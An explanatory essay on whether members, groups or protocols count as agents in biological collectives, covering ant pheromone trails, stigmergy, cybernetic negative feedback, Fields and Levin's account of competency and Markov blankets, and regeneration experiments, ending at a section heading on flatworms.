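# Agency in biological collectives: members, groups and protocols

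## Members, groups and protocols as candidates for agency

A biological collective is a set of living things whose joint activity produces an ordered result, such as cells that build an organ, termites that raise a mound, or bees that choose a nest site. No single participant holds a plan of the result, so biologists and philosophers have asked what, if anything, is the agent in such cases. Their answers conflict. An agent is, at minimum, a system that acts toward goals, and the positions differ over what to add to that definition.

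Foraging ants are a simple case. A worker leaves the nest and wanders, making more turns the further out she gets. When she finds food, she carries some home and leaves small deposits of pheromone, a chemical signal from her glands, along the way. Other workers that meet the deposits follow them. *Comparative Quantification of Trail-Following Behavior in Pest Ants* (2019) describes how a follower detects the vapour over the trail with receptors in her antennae and weaves in and out of it. Followers that reach the food add more deposits, so the scent on a busy path gets stronger and draws more ants, while the scent on a quiet path evaporates.

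An ant colony's foraging can look like a decision. When ants discover several food sources independently, the colony ends up using the one closest to the nest, even though no ant needs to have visited them all. In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1999) attribute this to the time between foragers. On a long route, the pheromone may fade before the next ant arrives, so the trail disappears, while ants on a short route pass often enough to maintain it.

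### Three candidates

The individual ants are the most obvious candidates for the agent, since each of them senses, moves and lays pheromone. The colony is another candidate because the colony, rather than any one ant, ends up exploiting the nearer source. A less familiar candidate is the trail rule that the ants follow. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) worked out such a rule in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*. An ant turns toward the side with more pheromone, by an angle proportional to the difference in pheromone between the two sides divided by their total. They assumed that she also marks the ground at a steady rate as she walks. The rule contains no term for food, distance or the shape of the trail network.

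A *member* is one individual part of a collective, such as an ant, a fish or a cell. A *group* is the particular set of members interacting at a given time, taken as one thing. A *protocol* is the set of rules by which members respond to one another and to their surroundings, and different members can follow the same protocol. A *substrate* is whatever carries out a process or bears a pattern, and could in principle be replaced while the process or pattern continues. Anyone who holds that the trail rule is the agent will regard the ants as its substrate, because the rule continues as workers die and younger ones replace them on the trail. The term is relative, since an ant's molecules are also replaced over time and by the same reasoning are the substrate of the ant.

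### A goal is more than an end state

A *goal*, in the minimal sense, is a state that a system tends to reach or restore despite disturbance. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) defines it in nearly the same way, as a stable end state that a system reaches and then sustains by changing its own component processes to correct for perturbations. The correction requirement matters because a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, from any point on the side, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

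Equifinality, the arrival at one result from many starting points, is not enough to make a system goal-directed. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021) adds that the direction must come from the system, or at least appear to, unlike that of a leaf blown by the wind. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, offers a sharper test, which is whether the system can move away from its destination for a while in order to reach it. A ball on a slope rolls to a low point and stays there, even if a much lower point lies just over a ridge. A goal-directed system can climb the ridge because its internal state carries information about the landscape. Watson treats this as a matter of degree. A ball with momentum will sometimes clear a small ridge, but it ranks very low on his scale because momentum records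 only one direction, and the ball loses that record when it turns.

*Competency* is the degree to which a system can reach its goal from new starting points, past obstacles and by different means. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Fields and Levin (2022) develop William James's idea of intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means into an account of how systems navigate spaces of possible states.

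Agency need not involve a conscious purpose. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, the science writer Philip Ball (2023) describes a film from the late 1950s in which a neutrophil, a kind of immune cell, crawls after a zigzagging bacterium until it catches and engulfs it. The cell presumably follows a chemical trail, and it does not need to think to do so. Ball cites Aristotle's point that purpose can be present even when nobody observes deliberation, and he reports that biologists now rarely make agency conditional on conscious intention. Many still avoid talking about purpose at all, partly because it suggests a designer or an overarching plan.

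### Goals as negative feedback

The standard engineering definition of a goal comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between a current state and a desired one. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

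Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour active if the object itself is the source of the energy in its output, and passive if all that energy comes from the immediate input. A thrown stone is passive, and by this standard so is the marble in the bowl. They call active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock is not purposeful, because its orderly movement has no final condition, and neither is a gun, because it can fire at random as easily as at a target. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. Its behaviour depends on *negative feedback*, in which the error between its present state and the goal controls its next action, and that action reduces the error.

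A household thermostat works in the same way. Suppose the target temperature *r* is 20 degrees and the room temperature *y* is 17. The error is *e* = *r* − *y* = 3 degrees, and a positive error switches the heater on. As the room warms, *e* shrinks, and at zero the heater goes off. If someone opens a window, *y* falls, *e* grows and the heater comes on again, without anyone having to foresee that the window would be opened. If the switch were reversed, so that warmth turned the heater on, the feedback would be positive, because each rise in temperature would cause a further rise, and the system would not restore the target temperature.

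Thermostats are much older than the theory. Living Control Systems reproduces a 1624 letter about Cornelis Drebbel's furnace, which could hold a fire at any chosen heat. It also reproduces a question from Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1950. They describe a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it.

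On this account, "teleological" behaviour means behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had fallen into discredit mainly because people took it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect. A thermostat needs no such cause, because the present temperature error turns the heater on. Their definition counts behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They conceded that this phrase was vague but kept the concept because they found it useful. Philosophers soon contested the proposal, including Taylor in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*.

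The definition is awkward to apply to ants. Trail-laying on its own is positive feedback, because more pheromone brings more ants, which lay more pheromone. This amplifies a difference between paths and corrects nothing. Several things limit the feedback. *The Effect of Trail Pheromone and Path Confinement on Learning* (2016) reports that black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) laid less pheromone on the way home where it had already built up. In *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) found that negative feedback from crowding at the food keeps colonies flexible even when recruitment is strong. Pharaoh's ants mark the unrewarding branch of a fork with a "no entry" pheromone, which *The Bayesian superorganism* (2020) suggests could stop an attractive trail from reinforcing itself unchecked. But limiting a trail is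 not enough to give it a goal. Evaporation limits a trail much as friction limits a rolling marble, and in neither case does anything measure an error against a target.

Hunger is a better case for a colony-level goal. Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency*, analysed films of *Camponotus sanctus* ants passing fluorescent food from mouth to mouth. Foragers went out less often as the colony filled up, and foraging frequency was, on average, proportional to the total empty space in the ants' crops, the organs in which they store liquid food. No forager needs to measure that total. She tends to move deeper into the nest when her own crop is more than about 45% full, and toward the exit when it is less full. She unloads quickly in a hungry colony and soon leaves again, but when the colony is nearly full she unloads slowly and takes a longer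 path through the nest.

A simulation with one forager and 89 nest ants reproduced the straight line from these local rules. In the thermostat comparison, the empty crop space is the error, the foraging rate is the heater, and the full colony is the target temperature, though the full colony does not appear in the forager's movement rule. The parallel is limited because the films followed starved colonies as they filled, so they show an approach to the full state but not a recovery from a later loss.

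### Stigmergy

An ant following a trail is guided partly by marks on the ground, outside any individual ant. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word *stigmergy* in 1959 for coordination through marks that members leave in their environment. Dorigo et al. (2000) quote his definition: "Stimulation of workers by the performance they have achieved". Grassé had studied termites as they rebuilt their nests. A termite drops a soil pellet that carries pheromone, the scent attracts other termites to add pellets there, and the heap grows into a pillar. Each worker responds to the current state of the structure, regardless of which termites built it.

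Stigmergy gave biologists a way to resolve an older dispute, which Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in 1911 that an ant colony is an organism, with its own nutrition, reproduction and protection, but he had no way to find the laws that held it together. The French biologist Etienne Rabaud disagreed, arguing that each insect works as if it were alone and that the collective work is only individual work set side by side. Stigmergy explains both impressions, because each insect can do its own task with little attention to its nestmates while the marks they all leave coordinate their work.

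An experiment by Smith in 1978 shows that a builder can manage with very little information. He studied a solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor*, which builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages. The completed form of each stage is the stimulus for the next. After the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the neck of the funnel. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first, over the hole, because the hole presented the same stimulus as the original nest entrance. A builder whose goal was one intact funnel would have patched the hole. The disturbance showed that the wasp was following a protocol that normally produces a funnel rather than pursuing that goal.

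Stigmergy also makes the boundary of the group unclear. If marks in the soil steer the members, anyone who calls the group an agent has to decide whether the marks are part of it. Defining a group as a set of members excludes the marks, even though any description of how the trail forms has to include them.

### Three meanings of "protocol"

People use "protocol" to mean an abstract rule, a rule in operation, or a rule that passes from one set of members to another, and a claim that is true of one of these may be false of the others.

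The *abstract rule*, "turn toward the stronger scent and keep marking", is what one could write on paper. It has no location, uses no energy and cannot be disturbed. Very different substrates can carry it out. Theraulaz and Bonabeau wrote down two rules for how the paper wasp *Polistes* builds its comb: add a cell where two walls already stand, and add one where three walls stand. Simulated builders that followed both rules at every opportunity produced an indented comb with several lobes. When the builders followed them with the probabilities found in natural colonies, 0.057 for two-wall sites and 0.55 for three-wall sites, the comb came out round, like a real one. Red harvester ants gather scattered seeds without any pheromone trail, and Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, model how brief antennal contacts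 regulate how many ants go out to forage. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* (2022) describes the same ants, which leave the nest faster the sooner others return with seeds, as one instance of a control rule that engineers also use.

A *running protocol* is the rule as actual members carry it out at a particular place and time. It has a current state, which an experimenter can disturb, and what it produces depends on more than the rule. In Grassé's termites, if there are too few builders, the pheromone on a pellet disappears before the next worker passes and no pillar forms. Above a critical density, pillars can emerge, although the rule is the same. The claim that "the protocol" builds pillars is therefore false of the abstract rule and at best true of the running protocol. This makes it harder to treat the protocol as the agent, because a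 running protocol includes the members and their marks and so begins to look like the group itself.

A *copied rule* has a line of descent. In a typical ant colony, that line runs through the queen and her mates rather than from one cohort of workers to the next. Successive cohorts follow the same trail rule because they inherit the disposition to follow it from those parents, and the colony's young queens and males carry it into new colonies. Such a rule can spread, vary and outlast every member that has followed it. Likeness alone does not prove copying, since the harvester ants and the engineered systems may share an abstract rule with no descent between them. It is also not settled how much of a group's pattern is passed on by copying. In slides from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST (2026)), Ikegami raises this question for cells, presenting the distribution of kinetic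 energy over four generations and asking whether it is a stably transmitted trait and whether interaction between cells affects its inheritance.

### Four positions

On the group view, the interacting members together become an agent when predictive and controlling power "shifts from individuals to the collective pattern", in the words of the OIST slides. On the protocol view, the agent is the organised pattern of interaction, which replaceable members carry out. A stricter view reserves agency for individuals that produce and maintain themselves, so a cell or an ant may qualify but a colony or a trail rule does not. Sceptics hold that mechanisms and natural selection already explain what these systems do, and that calling any of them an agent adds nothing.

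## Fields and Levin's account of competence in navigating spaces

Fields and Levin treat agency as a matter of degree and look for it in both members and groups, at every level from the molecules in a cell to communities of organisms. On their account, an agent moves through a space of possible states toward the ones it prefers. This can be the physical space in which animals walk and swim, but a cell also moves through a space when it changes which genes it expresses, as do the cells that together rebuild a limb.

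### Spaces and attractors

A space, in this sense, is a collection of states plus a measure of how far apart any two are. Biologists, for example, measure the distance between DNA sequences by counting the positions at which they differ. GATTACA and GACTATA differ at the third and sixth positions, so their distance is 2. With such a measure, one can describe a system's path through the space and the regions it tends to approach.

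Fields and Levin identify an organism's preferred states with *attractors*, the states toward which a system's own dynamics carry it. These include states that the organism maintains by *allostasis*, adjusting its internal settings as conditions change. But the bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, so the account needs a further criterion to rank a cell as more competent than a marble.

Fields and Levin locate agency in a system's competency at navigating a space. They equate this competency with intelligence in William James's sense, the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. Part of it is avoiding a *local optimum*, a state that is better than its neighbours but worse than a more distant one, such as the low point where Watson's ball comes to rest. They suggest that this ability could be developed into a formal measure of a system's IQ in a given space. Their clearest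 case of variable means is the newt kidney, where a single giant cell can bend around itself to form a tubule that several cells normally build together.

### Four kinds of space

*Transcriptional space* contains every possible pattern of gene expression. Its simplest version has two genes, A and B, each of which suppresses the other. The cell's state is a point on a plane, with the activity of A on one axis and the activity of B on the other. If A is slightly more active, it suppresses B, which lets A become even more active, and the point moves to the corner where A is high and B is low. If B is slightly more active, the point moves to the opposite corner. A real cell has thousands of such axes, and Fields and Levin acknowledge that nobody yet knows how flatworms exposed to barium, a poison they do not meet in the wild, find the handful of changes that let them survive it.

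*Physiological space* has axes such as the concentrations of different ions inside a cell. The cell moves through it by opening and closing ion channels. A huge number of different arrangements of individual ions can produce the same resting voltage. Fields and Levin count an implanted insulin pump as a simple robot that navigates physiological space.

*Morphospace* is the space of possible anatomical forms. Coiled shells are a simple example, since three numbers describe each one: how fast the cross-section of the tube grows with each turn, how far the tube lies from the axis of coiling, and how far it moves along that axis per turn. The shell is a flat spiral if the tube does not move along the axis and a tall spire if it moves far. Development and regeneration are paths through morphospace. A salamander's cells, for instance, regrow a limb from wherever it was cut and stop when the limb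 is complete.

People recognise intelligence most readily in ordinary three-dimensional space. *Bioelectric networks* attributes this to the human senses, which face outward. If people had something like a tongue facing into the bloodstream, they might find it natural to call the liver intelligent. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* moves by growing, so its path through physical space is also a path through morphospace, the space of possible body shapes.

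Fields and Levin propose that evolution reused one set of navigation strategies in many different spaces. Most cells have ion channels and electrical connections to their neighbours, and tissues used these to coordinate growth before neurons evolved. Nervous systems use the same components, but work in milliseconds instead of minutes. According to Fields and Levin, the reuse was possible because an error-correcting loop is modular. If an engineer replaces a thermostat's thermometer with a humidity sensor and its heater with a humidifier, the loop between them works as before. The shared molecular parts are good evidence of common ancestry but weaker evidence that the navigation strategy itself carried over, since evolution can also put old parts to new uses.

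### The boundary between a system and its environment

To describe a system as acting, one has to separate it from its surroundings. Fields and Levin do this with a *Markov blanket*, the set of states through which all influence between a system and its environment passes. If *i* stands for the internal states, *e* for the external states and *b* for the blanket, the condition is

*p*(*i*, *e* | *b*) = *p*(*i* | *b*) × *p*(*e* | *b*).

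Anyone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. For example, sugar dissolved a millimetre away from a bacterium affects the chemistry inside only by changing something at the cell's boundary, such as the state of a receptor.

Sensory blanket states carry influence inward, and active ones carry it outward. Fields and Levin add a third, thermodynamic sector, through which the system takes in usable energy and releases waste heat. The system gets no information from this sector, so it can never model its whole blanket.

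The blanket is a boundary in the space of joint states of a system and its environment, and a membrane or skin implements only part of it. Many blanket states concern things other than position, such as light, air pressure or chemical concentration. Fields and Levin compare the blanket to an application programming interface, the part of a program that determines what other programs can exchange with it and hides its inner workings.

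One consequence is that an experimenter, who is part of the system's environment, cannot determine from outside which internal standards the system uses to measure things. The experimenter can only model those standards and test the model's predictions. Fields and Levin call these standards *quantum reference frames*. Their biological example is the ratio between two forms of the protein CheY in a swimming bacterium. This ratio controls the direction in which the bacterium's flagella turn.

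The blanket is also symmetrical. A system's actions are its environment's perceptions, and vice versa, so an organism is "the environment" of its environment. A blanket can therefore show where two things meet, but not which of them is the agent.

### Free energy as a measure of surprise

Fields and Levin hold that a system which regulates its blanket has to predict what will happen there. They rely on the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 and which holds that any such regulator must be or contain a model of what it regulates. *Variational free energy* measures how badly the model is doing. In its standard form,

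*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)].

Here *o* is the input and *p*(*o*) is the probability the model assigned to it, so −ln *p*(*o*) is the surprise. The hidden causes of the input are *s*, and *q*(*s*) is the system's current estimate of them. The second term measures the gap between that estimate and the best one the model allows. It is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than the surprise.

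Suppose a bacterium's model gives a probability of 0.8 that food is near. It also gives a strong chemical signal a probability of 0.9 if food is near and 0.1 if it is far. The bacterium then receives a weak signal, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 under the model, so the surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If the bacterium keeps its estimate of 0.8 that food is near, *F* is about 1.86. Lowering that estimate to 0.31 reduces *F* to about 1.35, the minimum it can reach by changing its estimate alone. But the bacterium can also swim until the signal is strong. The model gave a strong signal a probability of 0.74, so *F* falls to about 0.30 once the bacterium updates its estimate again.

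In this example, the formalism represents the bacterium's goal, a preference for being near food, as an expectation of being near food. When that expectation fails, the bacterium can change its estimate or its position. Fields and Levin call the combined process *active inference*.

Making predictions uses metabolic energy, which is different from variational free energy. Fields and Levin expect a stressed cell's model to get worse until its search is close to a random walk, and they report that biologists have observed this in cells.

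### Splitting an unmanageable space

A blanket has far too many possible states for any organism to model them all. Fields and Levin suppose that it encodes at most *m* distinct values of each of *n* variables, and they set the number of dimensions at *N* = *nm*, with one axis for each "variable-value combination". That wording fits a product, *n* × *m*, though readers who know quantum theory may expect *m*ⁿ, the number of dimensions in the joint space of *n* parts with *m* levels each.

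Suppose a bacterium's blanket registers sugar, acidity and temperature, each at one of four levels. Then *n* = 3, *m* = 4 and *N* = *nm* = 12. Each state has a 1 on three of the twelve axes, one for each variable's current level, and a 0 on the other nine. Two states are √2 apart if they differ in one variable, 2 apart if they differ in two, and √6 apart if they differ in all three. If *N* were instead the power *mⁿ*, there would be 4³ = 64 axes, one for each joint state. Any two different states would then be √2 apart, so the distances would not show which states were close. The product therefore suits navigation better, although its distances still don't reflect whether temperature has changed by one level or by three.

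The difficulty for the organism is the number of joint states. With 20 variables of 10 values each, the product has only 200 axes but 10²⁰ joint states, and a complete model would need a probability for each state. If the variables fall into five groups of four that vary independently, five separate models need only 5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 probabilities in total.

Fields and Levin propose that organisms do something similar by modelling together the variables that change together. The apparent positions of objects change together as an animal moves, and a model of this pattern amounts to a model of three-dimensional space. Concentrations of chemicals also tend to change together, and swimming bacteria operate mainly in the resulting space of chemical gradients.

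Symmetry makes each smaller space easier to model. Moving an object does not change what it is, so an organism can use the same model of it everywhere. Organisms can find such symmetries by trying things out. Babies, for example, babble and wave their arms more or less at random, then make small variations on whatever proves interesting. Fields and Levin see an early form of this strategy in bacteria, which alternate between straight runs and random tumbles.

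### How a higher level steers its parts

The body contains organs, organs contain cells, and cells contain molecular networks. Fields and Levin hold that each level has its own goals in its own space, and they call this arrangement a *multi-scale competency architecture*. Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, cite their account as the formal treatment of the way many agents of different sizes and abilities coexist in one body.

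A higher level steers a lower one by changing what is easy for it to do. Suppose a cell always takes whichever of two options requires less energy. Staying as it is requires 3 units and dividing requires 5, so the cell does not divide. If a signal from the surrounding tissue lowers the energy required for dividing to 2, the same rule makes the cell divide, and when the signal stops, the cell stops dividing. The cell needs no information about the organ, and the organ does not have to manage the steps of cell division. In Fields and Levin's terms, the organ has deformed the cell's energy landscape, so that the cell serves the organ's goal by moving downhill on it.

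Lower levels also influence higher ones. When an amoeba switches on the gene for actin, a structural protein, it makes the material for a pseudopod, the extension it uses to crawl. Crawling lets the amoeba catch prey, and digesting the prey provides the energy for more gene expression.

Water running downhill also follows a gradient, but few people would call this an action or a decision. Fields and Levin explain the difference between the water and an organism by the number of levels in each. The water has only one level and simply minimises energy. In an organism, each level has its own goal and shapes the gradients of the level below to reach it.

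The number of levels alone cannot distinguish an organism from a river. A river cuts a bed that changes the path of all later water, so its larger structure does reshape the options of its parts. But the river has no goal, because nothing in it detects that the channel has moved and restores the old one. To tell the two apart, one first has to show that the higher level corrects errors. The hierarchy then explains how the higher level gets its parts to help.

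It is also unclear whether the colony itself shapes a forager's options. In the ants that Baltiansky and colleagues filmed, nestmates that are already full of food slow down a forager's unloading, which keeps her in the nest for longer. The nestmates do all of this reshaping through individual feedings, so "the colony" may name a further cause or may only summarise what the members do to one another.

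### Prediction and control as the test of agency

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) treats how much agency to attribute to a system as an experimental question. The right level is the one that gives an observer the best prediction and control for the effort and knowledge required. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, but Levin ties the choice of level to practical methods of changing what the system does.

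Levin arranges systems along an axis of *persuadability*. Mechanical clocks are at one end, because changing what a clock does requires altering its hardware, which takes detailed knowledge of its workings. Simple homeostatic circuits such as thermostats come next. To change their behaviour, a person has to know how to reset the target but not how the circuit reaches it. Animals that learn are further along, since a trainer can use rewards and punishments and leave the animal to change itself. Human beings are at the far end, because a rational argument can change what a person wants and plans to do.

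Overestimating a system's competence leads to talk about the hopes and dreams of thermostats, which doesn't improve predictions. Underestimating it leads observers to try to control every part separately when a simpler method would have worked. Fields and Levin regard these errors as equally serious, so they reject Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology that tells researchers to err on the side of attributing too little.

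The rule makes some attributions testable. If a tissue stores a target form, an experimenter should be able to change the resulting form by changing the stored target, without instructing each cell. If no such intervention works, the attribution loses its support. Levin adds that one can investigate his biological hypotheses, such as the role of electrical signals between cells in anatomical repair, without accepting that minds are everywhere.

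A system can be easy to control without being highly persuadable. A car, for example, is not highly persuadable, but a driver who knows very little about its engine can control it very well with a steering wheel. Levin's axis accounts for this because a system's place on it depends on the kind of method that works. Turning the wheel sets the direction of the tyres directly, whereas with cruise control the driver sets a target speed and the car corrects for hills.

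A harder problem is that effort and knowledge depend on the observer. A geneticist with a good laboratory may find it easy to control a cell through its genes, while a doctor without one may do better by treating the tissue as a system with a target. Fields and Levin accept this, saying that several observers' choices of space and level could be equally useful, and that an estimate of a system's intelligence is also a test of the observer's intelligence. A later section discusses whether agency that depends on an observer in this way explains anything.

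### Does the description exclude anything?

The most serious objection to the formal part of the account is that it is trivial. Fields and Levin write that Markov blankets and free-energy minimisation characterise every system that one can identify over time, from macromolecules to ecosystems, and they cite a model that treats the global climate in the same way. This description covers a rock, though not a drop of ink dispersing in water, which soon has no boundary. So saying that an organism minimises free energy does not distinguish it from a rock, and no observation of an organism that persists could count against the claim.

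Fields and Levin intend their account to be this broad. They describe a continuum that runs from magnets moving together, through bacteria swimming up a nutrient gradient, to people pursuing plans, because they find no point in evolution or development at which something entirely new begins. Levin defends unification by citing Newton, who used one concept of gravity for both falling objects and the moon, though he could have invented two.

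Newton's law of gravitation applies to everything with mass, but it makes a definite prediction only once someone supplies the masses and distances. Likewise, the free-energy formula predicted what the bacterium in the example would do only when combined with a model containing the numbers 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Spector and Graham (2022) object that the free-energy principle does not identify the variables, large-scale or small-scale, needed to understand how a brain works. If that is right, the predictions come from the particular model rather than the principle.

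The claims about competency are more defensible than the formal claims because a system can fail a test of competency. Smith's mud-building wasp could have passed a test of reaching "one intact funnel", but it failed. Researchers can run and interpret that experiment without a Markov blanket, so the empirical half of the account can hold even if the formal half turns out to be empty.

A test of competency is informative only if the experimenter specifies the goal and the space in advance. Otherwise, after a failure, an observer can always choose a different goal at which the system succeeds, such as "no round hole left uncovered" for the wasp.

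### The dispute over Markov blankets

A separate objection concerns what a Markov blanket is. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) traced the concept back to its origin in statistics and argued that its meaning had since changed. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, explains in a summary of the work that they use "Pearl blankets" for the original, instrumental use, in contrast to the later and apparently realist use, in which the blanket is the actual boundary between an agent and its environment. Commentators call the second kind "Friston blankets", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the free-energy principle.

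A standard example from statistics shows how much the two differ. Suppose a model has three variables, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and the first two cause the third. The Pearl blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, so the blanket of "rain" is the wet grass and the sprinkler. This is useful for calculation because someone who knows those two can ignore every other variable when estimating whether it rained. But the sprinkler is not part of the surface of the rain. The blanket is a property of the model, and a modeller who chose different variables would get a different one.

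*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the critique with commentaries that differ on how much of the idea to keep. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that drawing conclusions about what exists from a modelling tool is dangerous. But they think the sharp division into two kinds is a mistake, because interpretations form a continuum from the instrumental to the ontological. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge the critics' view of blankets from a realist position. A realist can argue that when a model with a certain boundary predicts a cell very well, a good explanation is that the cell has a boundary with that structure.

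Other commentators went further than the critics. *The emperor has no blanket! (2022)* argues that Friston blankets would not do what their supporters want even if everyone accepted them as a theoretical construct. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that both kinds of blanket are the wrong tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the organism. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing (2022)* objects that the definition is too flexible and hides the difference between observing a system and intervening in it. To find out what its own actions cause, an organism has to represent where it ends and the world begins, which puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

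Fields and Levin's paper contains both uses. They describe blankets as theoretical tools that hide implementation details, and they say that observers define problem spaces. They also call blankets universal structures and treat the cell membrane as the physical implementation of part of one. The critique does little damage to the first use, but it weakens any argument that a colony or a tissue must be an agent because it has a blanket, since a modeller can draw a blanket around almost any convenient set of variables.

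The blanket also does not settle the boundary problem that stigmergy raised. A modeller can satisfy the definition either by treating the pheromone on the ground as part of the environment, to predict the ants alone, or by including it in the system, to predict the whole trail.

### Remapping the space itself

So far the space has stayed the same while the system moves through it. In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026), Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, including Fields and Levin, argue that this navigation is only half of cognition. A system that learns also changes the space by bringing new information from experience into the internal representation in which it navigates, a process they call *remapping*.

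The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, forms a new spatial map when an animal enters an unfamiliar place. Similarly, the immune system shuffles gene segments to make antibodies that recognise molecules it has not encountered before. In blind people, brain areas that would otherwise process vision can come to represent sound.

Within the continuum, the ability to remap separates systems that learn from those that only regulate, a useful distinction that free-energy minimisation alone does not make. A thermostat corrects errors along one fixed axis and never adds a second. An animal that learns to treat a sound as a sign of food has changed which states count as near its goal.

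Hartl and colleagues also ask what keeps remapping within workable limits. Their answer uses an *embedding*, by which they mean a map from a high-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one that preserves some of its structure. A cell's chemistry has tens to hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and most states in that space are incompatible with life. An organism doesn't have to store a list of the lethal ones, because its chemistry takes place in three-dimensional space, where molecules have to fit together and some have to stay close to others. Selection preserves the arrangements that work. Hartl and colleagues point out that fitting consistently into space and time is necessary for life but not sufficient, because the chemistry of a burst and dying cell fits just as well.

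The same paper addresses part of the triviality charge, perhaps unintentionally. Hartl and colleagues say that in a radically unfamiliar environment, an organism's Markov blanket tends to collapse, its model breaks down, and it dies. So an organism can lose its blanket, which gives the concept some content over the course of a life. But this still does not distinguish a living cell from a rock, which can also break up.

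Hartl and colleagues extend the argument to artificial intelligence. Language models represent words as points in a space where related meanings lie close together, and each layer of the model adjusts those points to suit the surrounding text. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Hartl and colleagues regard both kinds of model as remapping and navigating a space by repeatedly correcting errors. The similarity is real at that level of description, but many ordinary numerical methods also reduce an error step by step, so it does not show that these systems have goals in the sense that an organism does.

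### Communities, evolution and protocols

Fields and Levin list communities and ecosystems among the systems that have blankets and minimise free energy, and they say the same type of dynamic operates at the scale of communities as in molecules, cells, tissues and organisms. They cite *quorum sensing*, in which bacteria respond to chemical signals that reflect how many others are nearby, as an early form of social relations. They also describe cultures as spaces of information in which innovations spread and pass between generations.

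The claims about communities support the group view, but less strongly than the claims about tissues do. The paper's detailed cases of recovery after disturbance concern cells and organs. For communities, the argument relies mainly on the formal framework, which applies to everything. To show that an ant colony is an agent, one would need evidence that the colony itself corrects errors.

Fields and Levin are more tentative about evolution. In a list of questions for future research, they suggest that it may be possible to model evolutionary search as "a kind of meta-agent" that searches the space of fitness. They do not claim that evolution knowingly seeks particular ends, but they think it "may not be completely blind either". They offer no results to support this proposal.

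Fields and Levin do not state in the 2022 paper that a protocol is an agent and that its members are the substrate, though some passages come close. They call their view of agency substrate-independent, and they say that the dynamics of certain networks do not depend on the material that implements them. In his framework paper, Levin also stresses that a self can outlast drastic changes in its material, as when a moth keeps memories from its life as a caterpillar although its brain is rebuilt in between.

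Substrate independence means that different materials can support an agent, or that one agent can survive a change of material. In each case the agent is still a particular system with a boundary, a current state and a history. The protocol thesis makes the further claim that the agent is the pattern of interaction itself. Hartl and colleagues use "interaction protocols" to mean an observer's methods for dealing with a system, such as rewiring or training it, not the rules that members follow among themselves. A defender of the protocol thesis can borrow substrate independence from Fields and Levin, but has to argue separately for the further claim.

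## Experiments on cells and tissues that reach the same form by different routes

Smith's wasp failed a test of whether it was working toward one intact funnel. Biologists have run comparable tests on tissues by cutting, poisoning or rearranging them and recording what grows. In most of these experiments the tissue reaches its normal form, which is consistent with a goal but also with simpler explanations. A few experiments are more informative because they changed the form the tissue grows back.

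### Limbs, faces and kidney tubules

A salamander regrows a lost limb and stops when the limb is complete. *Bioelectric networks* treats this as behaviour of the whole organ that emerges from a network of cells. Tadpoles with scrambled faces still become largely normal frogs. In newts with enlarged cells, the kidney tubules keep their usual diameter because fewer cells make up the wall.

All three fit James's definition of intelligence, since the same result comes about by different means. But none of them requires a stored description of the result. Suppose the cells along a limb carry position values from 1 at the shoulder to 10 at the fingertips, the surface of a wound always takes the value 10, and cells divide wherever two neighbours differ by more than 1. A cut at 4 puts a 4 next to a 10, so new cells fill in 5 to 9. After a cut at 7, they fill in only 8 and 9. Both times, growth stops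 when the limb is complete, without any comparison between the limb and a plan.

Local rules might also explain the other two cases. An organ in the face could keep moving until it touches the right neighbours. A chemical signal that spreads a fixed distance could set the width of a tubule regardless of cell size. An experimenter can test whether a tissue stores a target form by looking for a brief intervention after which the tissue builds and repairs a different one.

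### Flatworms that regrow barium-tolerant heads

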